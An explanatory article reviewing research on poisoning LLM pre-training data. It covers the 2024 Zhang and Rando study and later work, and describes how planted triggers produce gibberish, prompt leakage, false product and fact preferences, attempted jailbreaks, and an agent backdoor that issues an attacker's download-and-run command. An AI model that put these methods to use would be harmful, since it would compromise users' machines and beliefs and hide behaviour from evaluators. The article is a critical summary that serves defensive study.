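# Persistent pre-training poisoning of large language models

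## What is pre-training poisoning, and how did the 2024 study test it?

Pre-training poisoning is an attack on a language model through the text it first learns from. The attacker writes documents and puts them on web pages that AI developers are likely to collect. If the documents reach the training data, the finished model may behave in a way the attacker chose, even though the attacker never had access to the developer's code or computers. Developers collect trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, far more than anyone could read.

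*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to run this attack on large language models from beginning to end. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, trained models from scratch on data containing a small share of poison, used clean data to turn them into chatbots, and measured how much of the planted behaviour remained. The final version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

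### Training, backdoors and triggers

The first stage of building a chatbot is pre-training, in which developers train a model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. They do this by gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model acquires most of its general abilities in this stage, but it can only continue text and does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

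Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example conversations with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Many developers add reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for its own successful outputs, such as completed tasks. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The US standards agency NIST (2025) depicts pre-training as using plentiful, low-quality raw internet data, and the later steps as using small, high-quality sets of human-written material.

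NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, a model trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. If the trigger were a made-up word, the model would normally give a pancake recipe in English, but would give it in German if the request included that word. A tester who did not know the word would see nothing unusual, so Souly and colleagues warn that standard evaluations can miss backdoors.

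Poisoning can also work without a secret trigger word. For example, an attacker might want a chatbot to recommend one brand of printer over another to everyone who asks.

The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker wrote. If one document in a thousand is poisoned and all are the same length, the rate is 0.1%.

### What researchers knew beforehand

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had shown two ways that outsiders could alter web data before developers collect it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve new content from the old address. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images. Other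 datasets are snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia makes its snapshots on a predictable schedule, an attacker can insert text shortly before one is made, and the snapshot will keep it even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on an image model, using a private copy of the data, and did not tamper with any real dataset. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They ran no such test on language models, including those that had gone through safety training.

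In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues had used fine-tuning to give language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

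Zhang and colleagues started from this result. Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors after pre-training, in a separate stage with large amounts of malicious data. Few outsiders could plausibly get access to a model between pre-training and safety training. The finding also might not apply to poisoning during pre-training, because a backdoor that a model has just learned from concentrated malicious data might survive safety training better than one it learned months earlier from sparsely scattered documents. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training from scratch could behave quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model.

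Anwar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that nobody had yet demonstrated pre-training poisoning of a language model, and they named cost as a key obstacle. Even the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, had taken 184,320 GPU-hours to train. They proposed a cheaper substitute, which was to take an openly available, partly trained model and continue its training on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues had access to an industrial computing cluster and trained from scratch instead.

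### The attacker

The attacker in these experiments can only add text documents, with any content, to the pre-training data, up to a fixed share of its tokens. In most of the experiments the share was 0.1%, or 1 billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. The documents are placed at random positions, so the attacker cannot choose when the model trains on them. This limits the attacker somewhat, because text near the end of training appears to have a stronger effect on the model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put statistical watermarks into a model's training data and found the later ones easier to detect.

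The attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and has no influence over post-training.

The attacker also doesn't know the chat template. A chatbot processes a conversation as one continuous text, with fixed markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, and each family of models has its own markers. The researchers wrote their poison as chats, using the public templates of five other models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and Falcon. The models under attack use a different template, made of reserved tokens that nobody can produce by typing ordinary characters into a web page. The attack therefore succeeds only if the model carries a behaviour over from the chat formats in the poison to a format introduced in post-training.

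This attacker is a little better informed than the description suggests, because for two of the attacks the researchers took the user's questions in the poison from OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, public datasets they also used for post-training. A real attacker could not count on this overlap, but it probably matters little, since the test questions came from elsewhere and the poison still had the wrong template.

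Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who poisons the pre-training data, not one who edits the post-training data. They grant that direct access to post-training allows more potent attacks, but consider it less practical because companies keep that data private, curate it heavily and often check it by hand. A pre-training corpus is too large to check that way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a later study with several of the same authors.

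Attackers could also poison fine-tuning data, but it is harder to reach than pre-training data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, although researchers have studied this route less. NIST also lists instruction tuning and human feedback as possible targets, since developers may recruit large numbers of people to supply the data. But an attacker needs a job or an accomplice to get into a contractor's dataset, while anyone with a website can publish text that a crawler may pick up.

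The budget of 0.1% is easier to criticise. Developers train larger models on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage requires volumes that Souly and colleagues call unrealistically large. Carlini and colleagues cite 11 trillion tokens as the efficient amount of training data for a model with 500 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 11 billion tokens, 110 times as many as the 2024 study used in any one model. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless think the rate is achievable, arguing that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison more than 0.1% of a typical corpus.

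### The training runs

The researchers used OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish the code and the training data. They took OLMo's standard designs with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and made three more, with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, by changing the number and width of the layers.

The researchers used 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus behind the original OLMo models, for pre-training, about 5% of a full OLMo run. They mixed poison into this sample and trained a separate set of models for each of four attacks, which aimed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a chosen product or false fact. They also trained models the same way without poison for comparison.

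At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker contributes 100 million of the 100 billion training tokens. For the gibberish attack, the researchers also tested lower rates. At 0.001%, the attacker contributes 1 million tokens, roughly ten novels' worth of ordinary English prose. At 0.0001%, the lowest rate in the study, the attacker contributes 100,000 tokens.

Post-training followed the published recipe for Meta's Llama 3 and used no poisoned data. The researchers first applied SFT, using conversations from OpenAssistant to make the models helpful and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF to make them safe. Some of those preferred answers are unsafe, so the researchers removed them with Llama-Guard-2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They then applied DPO with the same two datasets. Clean and poisoned models went through the same steps, so any consistent difference between them afterward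 should come from the poison.

The whole project took about 175 zettaFLOPs, or 1.75 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The training runs were short because of how much computation they required. Longer runs would have produced more capable models but allowed fewer experiments. The team settled on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, but the actual ratio varies widely with model size because every model got the same 100 billion tokens. The benchmark averages in the table below are those Zhang and colleagues report for clean models before post-training.

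| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Average on eight benchmarks | Fully trained OLMo of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 million | about 166 | 47% | – |
| 1 billion | 100 | 49% | 56% |
| 2 billion | 50 | 50% | – |
| 4 billion | 25 | 50% | – |
| 7 billion | about 14 | 51% | 63% |

The largest model has more than eleven times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only four points higher. The bigger models had much less training for their size, so comparisons across sizes in this study need caution.

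### What counts as persistence

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect, compared with the clean models, after both SFT and DPO. They set no minimum size for the effect and do not require the attack to achieve its goal reliably. An attack that shifts a model's preference between two products by several percentage points counts as persistent, as does one that makes a model respond with gibberish to nearly every triggered prompt.

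The definition also leaves out how much of the effect post-training removed. Most of the attacks target conversations, which a model fresh from pre-training does not handle well, and the researchers give only sample outputs for that stage. Because their measurements begin after SFT, they can show that some of the effect remained at the end of post-training, but not what fraction.

Small effects need careful interpretation because there appears to be only one training run for each combination of poisoning setting, model size and training stage. The team planned to release 105 saved models, which matches seven settings times five sizes times three stages. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point produce different models, so a narrow gap between one poisoned model and one clean model could partly reflect that randomness. A gap that recurs at all five sizes is better evidence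 that poisoning had an effect.

### How close the models come to real ones

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as an approximation of industrial pre-training, and judge that their models lost little enough ability from the short runs to stand in for fully trained ones. On some tests, though, the loss is considerable. The 7B model scored 25% on the harder set of school science questions in the benchmark, about what guessing would give on questions with four options, while the fully trained OLMo scored 37%. This gap matters for attacks that need fluent, sensible answers, though it may not for a simple planted behaviour. If an attack that needs such answers fails in these models, that is only weak evidence that it would fail in a more capable one.

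Bordt and Pawelczyk, who were not on the original team, planted two of the same backdoors, gibberish and prompt repetition, in a newer OLMo model with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens of training data. The poison for both backdoors totaled 235 million tokens, or 0.11% of the training data. They report that the replication succeeded, and that the model repeated a significantly larger part of its prompts when the trigger was present.

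The study's post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's. It ended with DPO and did not include RL, which is now a standard part of building agents that use tools and carry out tasks. RL rewards a model for completing thousands of tasks, and this further training could remove what the model learned from the poison. Hu and colleagues later used the same budget of 100 billion tokens and added RL.

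## Which planted behaviours survived safety training, and which did not?

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after SFT and DPO. Poisoned models produced gibberish or repeated their prompts when the trigger appeared, and they gave higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers about certain products and facts. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably increase the share of unsafe answers.

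The three successful attacks differed considerably in strength. The gibberish attack worked almost every time, while the attack on beliefs shifted only some comparisons in the attacker's favour. Zhang and colleagues measured each attack differently, so the percentages are hard to compare.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a model useless whenever the trigger is in its input. One target is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A single fetched page containing the trigger could spoil the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishers might put the trigger on their own pages to keep chatbots from using their copyrighted text.

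Each planted document was a short chat in which the user entered the trigger and the assistant replied with a random string of 256 bytes. The string was different in every document, so the model could not learn the attack by memorising one reply and had to learn to produce random-looking characters in general.

The researchers tested the post-trained models on ordinary instructions from Unnatural Instructions, a public dataset, with the trigger added to the end of each. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100 under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta.

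Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The judge model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and 100 if every token has a probability of 1%. The threshold of 100 therefore selects text whose typical token had less than a 1% chance of coming next. Fluent English scores far lower. A fluent answer that was wrong or irrelevant would not count as gibberish, so the test detects only the kind of failure the attacker planted.

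After both SFT and DPO, up to 100% of the poisoned models' individual responses to triggered prompts were gibberish, so the attacker did not need several attempts per prompt. Without the trigger, the responses of poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable in perplexity. The models also showed no significant differences on general benchmarks.

A plausible reason the gibberish persisted is that post-training never directly discouraged it. SFT and DPO taught the poisoned models to respond well to ordinary requests, but the clean conversations presumably contained no examples of the trigger followed by a good answer. The study did not test this explanation.

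Because denial of service was the most potent attack, the researchers used it to look for the smallest effective amount of poison. They trained models of all five sizes from scratch at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. For every size, the results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but not at 0.0001%. The minimum for models trained on 100 billion tokens therefore lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens.

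The abstract describes this result as applying to "simple attacks like denial-of-service", but the researchers tested only denial of service at poisoning rates below 0.1%. The other attacks may need more poison. The sweep also cannot show whether the share of poison or its absolute amount matters, because every model had the same amount of training data, so the two changed together.

### Context extraction

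Developers often give a chatbot private instructions, and a conversation may also contain a user's personal information. A context extraction attack makes the model repeat this text when the trigger appears. People can already get some chatbots to reveal their instructions by wording a request cleverly, but this can take many attempts, which a backdoor would make unnecessary.

In the planted documents, the user asked a harmless question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeated the question word for word. For the test, the researchers again added the trigger to prompts from Unnatural Instructions. They scored each response by its longest common subsequence with the prompt, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

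leakage = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the prompt

In one sample from the 7B model before post-training, the model reproduced the first 15 and last 9 words of a 39-word prompt but left out the 15 in between. Counting words instead of tokens, the leakage is 24 ÷ 39, or 62%. Zhang and colleagues describe this copy as exact, but the sample they print is missing those 15 words. Their sample from the 7B model after post-training is closer to the goal, since the model repeated a long instruction to the end and then added some text of its own.

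The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and kept the highest leakage score. They reasonably assumed that an attacker can query a chatbot repeatedly, but keeping only the best score can make an unreliable backdoor look strong. If a model copied the whole prompt in 20% of its responses and none of it in the rest, its average leakage would be 20%, but its expected best score out of ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A real attacker also does not have the original prompt to score responses against, though several matching responses would be a good clue that it had leaked.

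For comparison, the researchers gave clean models a handwritten request, taken from earlier work by three members of the team, to reveal the prompt. The backdoor extracted less text than this request in the 604-million-parameter model but more in the larger models. Its advantage also grew as the attacker sampled more responses.

This is a harder comparison than the one for gibberish, where clean models received the same trigger as poisoned ones. With that baseline here, even a weak backdoor would have stood out, because a clean model would not be expected to repeat its prompt in response to a meaningless trigger. The result at 604 million parameters therefore means that the backdoor was less useful than an existing method, but post-training may not have removed it.

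In the October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models might be more inclined to pick up malicious patterns during pre-training. In the 2025 ICLR version, they suggested instead that larger models might be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right, because the attack works only if a model has learned the backdoor and can also copy a long text accurately.

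The tests also do not reproduce the theft of a developer's private instructions, which motivates the attack. In the poison and in the printed test sample, the text to copy is in the same user message as the trigger. A developer's instructions usually come earlier, in a separate part of the input, and the researchers report no separate results for instructions placed there.

### Belief manipulation

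The attack on beliefs has no trigger. It aims to make the model favour one product over a competitor, or one false statement over a true one, for anyone who asks. This makes it useful for advertising and propaganda, because the attacker does not have to get a secret string into other people's conversations.

The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Boeing and Airbus, and randomly picked one product in each pair to favour. They also chose 50 factual comparisons and always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each of the 100 pairs, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that supported the attacker's choice and one that contradicted it. The researchers put 40 of each pair's questions in the poisoned data, with only the supporting answers, and kept the other 10 for testing.

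The model saw each planted exchange many times. The 40 questions for each of 100 pairs make 4,000 different exchanges, and a poisoning rate of 0.1% gave the attacker 100 million tokens to fill. Even if each exchange were 100 tokens long, it would have to appear about 250 times to fill them.

To test a model, the researchers gave it a held-out question and calculated the probability of each of the two prepared answers. In their printer example, one answer says that HP's printers use ink more efficiently than Epson's, and the other swaps the two brands. The attack succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring HP.

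The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the attacker's answer the higher probability. A clean model also does this sometimes, by chance or because it has not learned the relevant fact, so the effect of the poison is the poisoned model's score minus the clean model's score.

After post-training, poisoned models were consistently more likely than clean ones to favour the attacker's answer, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on an axis that ends at 25 percentage points, so the attack changed the outcome of at most about a quarter of the comparisons. The axis for the scores ends at 80%, so even the most affected models still favoured the other answer in roughly a fifth of cases or more.

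The model could give one prepared answer a higher probability than the other and still be very unlikely to produce either. In a real conversation, it might say instead that each printer has its strengths. A small change in probability can also reverse a close comparison. The researchers print one response in which the poisoned 7B model, after post-training, wrongly stated that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both. They do not report how often the models made such statements in answers the models wrote themselves.

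The held-out questions covered the same pairs in new wording. The preference carried over to them, so the models had learned more than the exact sentences in the poison. But these questions do not measure how far a false belief spreads. A model that favours Mont Blanc in a direct comparison with Everest might still name Everest as the tallest mountain in the world, or give the correct heights of both.

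The models' limited ability also matters. A model with little training may never have firmly learned that elephants are heavier than hippopotamuses, so the poison would be adding a missing fact rather than replacing a learned one. Poisoning could be harder in a fully trained model if the correct fact appeared thousands of times in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the bias post-training removed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on three of the same product pairs. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised the score by 19 points before SFT but by only 2.6 points after.

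### Jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Attackers usually have to search for one after the model is finished. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a universal jailbreak during pre-training, so that adding one trigger to any harmful request would make the chatbot answer it.

The planted documents were chats in which the user made a harmful request, followed by the trigger, and the assistant gave an unsafe answer. After post-training, the researchers added the trigger to requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used the classifier Llama-Guard-2 to find the share of unsafe answers. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones by this measure.

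However, the trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. In one example, a clean model answered a triggered request safely, while the poisoned model gave a muddled reply with hints of unsafe content. A count of unsafe answers does not capture this change, because a refusal and a harmless jumble of words both count as safe.

Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation of this result between the two versions of the paper. In the October 2024 preprint, they wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor", and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived. By this explanation, a backdoor planted in pre-training was easier to remove than one planted in fine-tuning.

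In the ICLR version, Zhang and colleagues write that SFT and DPO did not cause the jailbreaking attack to fail, because the models could not reliably produce the planted behaviour "even before any safety training". To comply with a harmful request, a model has to understand it and write a coherent answer. The models did not learn to do this from the small amount of poison. The researchers suggest that jailbreaking requires more examples than the other attacks, and that it may be difficult in practice to achieve through pre-training data alone.

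This later explanation is the one to cite as the researchers' view. The two explanations are easy to confuse because both versions of the paper have the same abstract, and Zhang and colleagues had not posted a revised preprint as of January 2026. A reader who finds only the preprint will see the claim that safety training removed the backdoor.

The later explanation also fits the results better. If safety training had erased the backdoor, the poisoned models should have responded to the trigger much as the clean ones did. Their replies were incoherent instead, which suggests that they had learned to associate the trigger with some change in behaviour but could not carry out the behaviour the attacker wanted. The other attacks required simpler behaviour, since a model can produce random characters without understanding the request and can repeat a prompt by copying words already in its input.

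The direct evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The researchers did not measure how often the models gave unsafe answers before post-training. The one response they print from the pre-trained 7B model begins as if to help with a harmful request, then drifts into nonsense. By contrast, they judged, also from samples, that the pre-trained models produced the planted behaviour almost perfectly for context extraction and belief manipulation.

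To show that safety training removes a backdoor, an experiment has to start with a model that reliably gives unsafe answers when the trigger is present, and then find that it no longer does so after safety training. Zhang and colleagues did not have a working jailbreak to start with, so their failed jailbreak is not evidence that safety training removes backdoors. Their result also does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which the backdoors worked before safety training began.

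The result also leaves open whether the attack would work on a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues consider it possible that a sufficiently capable model, trained on enough poison, would learn to comply with harmful requests. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in 2026 does not resolve this question, because it made models produce a fixed command rather than new answers to such requests.

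## Do larger models and newer training methods keep the poison or remove it?

Zhang and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of model size on poisoning, because their larger models also had less training for their size. Both factors probably matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poison worsened a model's predictions of clean text. The relation between the poisoning rate and the damage changed with model size and over the course of training. The study did not test backdoors, which may behave differently.

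Later studies found different effects of model size. In one, the amount of poison needed to plant a simple backdoor did not increase with model size. In another, a backdoor in command-line agents was stronger in larger models. In a third, SFT removed more of a planted bias from larger models than from smaller ones.

### How much poison a larger model needs

Souly and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on an amount of data suited to their size, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

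The researchers planted the 2024 study's gibberish backdoor in documents rather than chats. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

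The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13B model, which trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's data, more than 20 times their share of the larger model's data, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both models. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

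The figure of 420,000 tokens fits the 2024 results, where the threshold for denial of service lay between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The match is only rough, because the two studies used documents of different kinds and lengths, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. They chose gibberish because a model can already produce it during pre-training, when they took their measurements. Their 250 documents are enough to plant the backdoor, but it may not last through SFT and DPO. In the 2024 study, the smallest amount of poison whose effect clearly lasted was larger, at 1 million tokens.

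In a second experiment, the researchers took a half-trained 6.9B model from the open Pythia family and continued its pre-training with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Poison introduced early in pre-training may therefore fade before post-training begins.

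### A backdoor in command-line agents

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and a longer post-training process. They pre-trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that answer a request with a command for the user's computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, the model needs to memorise only one command to give the attacker lasting control of the machine.

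All post-training data was clean. SFT used about 144,000 examples, made up of a main set split evenly between terminal use and general tasks, plus safety conversations. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of answers about safety. RL then rewarded the models for solving command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's involvement. The table gives attack success rates after RL at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over three runs.

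| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, are the shares of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable when the trigger is a path that a company's staff use every day. The single-attempt rate, which was 1.8% for the rare string, is more informative for a trigger that an agent reads once on a web page.

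The rare-string successes also came from a small group of prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with the roughly 44% (1 − 0.982³²) expected if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt.

The gap between the triggers may come partly from the test prompts. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when a file last changed, and the researchers had removed any tasks that involved downloading or installing. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison was responsible. But Hu and colleagues don't report testing the poisoned models on the same setup requests with a different path, so it is hard to know how much depended on the company's name.

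#### Why the backdoor appeared after SFT

On average, the backdoor was weak after pre-training and strong after SFT. For the 4B model with the file-path trigger, the rate of success within 32 attempts was 30.2% after pre-training, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. The 30.2% figure averages three runs, one at 85% and two below 5%.

The SFT data contained no poison, so it cannot have taught the models the link between the trigger and the command. According to Hu and colleagues, a pre-trained model has not yet learned the chat template used in the test prompts. SFT teaches the template and how to answer with commands, and the model can then act on what it learned from the poison. A developer who tests a model only before SFT could therefore miss the backdoor.

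DPO and RL made little difference to the backdoor. This is the first evidence that a backdoor from pre-training can survive RL, but the RL was light. It covered 200 tasks, and the model had to solve each in a single response. Commercial agents go through much longer RL on tasks with many steps.

#### Why stated rules worked better than imitated chats

The results above come from poison that stated a rule in ordinary prose. For example, a document written like a changelog or a software engineer's note might mention in passing that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues also tried poison that imitated conversations, the method used in the 2024 study. In the 4B model, the stated rules succeeded within 32 attempts on 92.7% of file-path prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

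The researchers suggest that poison that imitates a conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while poison that states a rule teaches something more like a fact about the world. Post-training teaches the agent how to use commands but never corrects the false fact, so the agent can still apply it in a new format.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The imitated conversations did not work after pre-training either, so the researchers never saw post-training remove a working backdoor planted this way. The prose documents also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the conversations, and this variety may have helped the models generalise. Whichever explanation is right, the 2024 study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve with the same amount of text, because it used only imitated conversations.

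#### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison in the 4B model, using stated rules and the rare string. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 1,000 test prompts, that is about 22 responses out of 32,000. The command never appeared in the same tasks without the trigger. The effect seems real but very weak, and it comes from one training run. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the command appeared slightly less often, for 0.8% of prompts within 32 attempts, which the researchers attributed to random variation between runs.

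The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor in models up to 13B. The researchers also tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the command never appeared. Their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained fewer tokens. Still, while 250 documents can be enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, an attacker who wants a specific command seems to need far more.

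#### Did size make the backdoor stronger?

Hu and colleagues report that attack success rises with model size and expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. In the main experiment, average success rose with each increase in model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. With the file path trigger and 32 attempts, the three 1.7B runs ranged from 24% to 84%, while the 4B runs ranged from 88% to 97%.

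The main experiment has the same weakness as the 2024 study, because every model saw 100 billion tokens. In a few extra runs, the researchers gave the smaller models less data, in proportion to their size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success within 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. These were single runs, and the 1.7B result was more than twice that of any of the three 1.7B runs with ten times as many poisoned documents. Random variation could explain it, but so could the smaller corpus, in which the poison made up a larger share than it did for the 4B model. The steady rise with size is therefore well supported only for models that train on the same data.

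### A bias that faded more in larger models

Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern for belief manipulation. They pre-trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and planted a preference for one product over a competitor. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to the models' preference for the attacker's product, compared with clean models of the same size.

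| Parameters | After pre-training | After SFT | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models picked up the bias about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in SFT, even though they had trained on more poisoned tokens (the same share of a larger corpus). More poison also made little difference at 1.3B, where raising the poisoning rate from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the effect after SFT from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

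The results probably differ from those of Hu and colleagues because the two studies implanted different kinds of behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor needs a trigger, which clean post-training data would rarely, if ever, contain. The product bias has no trigger and affects ordinary answers, which SFT changes. An assistant that learns to give balanced answers may lose a preference for one brand even if no training example mentions that brand. Larger models might learn this more thoroughly, though neither study tested the idea.

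The form of the poison also differed. Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of different documents, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 handwritten texts for each pair of products. If a text was about 50 tokens long, the 1.3B model read each one some 26,000 times, so it may have learned the wording more than the claim. A version of these texts without labels for the speakers or for question and answer had no effect at 1.3B after SFT, so plain prose alone was not enough to make the bias last. But the unlabeled texts still answered a question about the products and did not state a rule for the model to follow.

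The model sizes in the two studies overlap little. Graf and colleagues saw most of the decline below 709 million parameters, where Hu and colleagues trained only one model, at 0.6B. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining bias rose by 1.7 points, but the test was small and the difference may be chance.

The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so they could calculate how much of an existing bias SFT removed. Hu and colleagues counted commands that the agents wrote themselves. A larger model may produce the command more often because it is better at writing commands, even if post-training weakens the learned association as much as in a smaller model. Hu and colleagues' results show that larger agents were more dangerous after post-training, but not that they retained more of the poison.

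To settle the question, researchers would have to plant both behaviours in the same models and give them the same post-training. Size alone is unlikely to remove a bias, since Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose poison was far more varied, still measured one in models with up to 7B parameters.

### Poison added during fine-tuning

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that clean training can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In both, the researchers put the poison into fine-tuning data, so the results may not apply to poison in pre-training data.

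Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. The attack succeeded 0–0.2% of the time after SFT. After RL with clean tasks and a clean reward, it succeeded 40–98% of the time on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. The tool can return correct answers every time, so a model that happens to call it earns more reward than one that works alone, and RL makes the calls more frequent.

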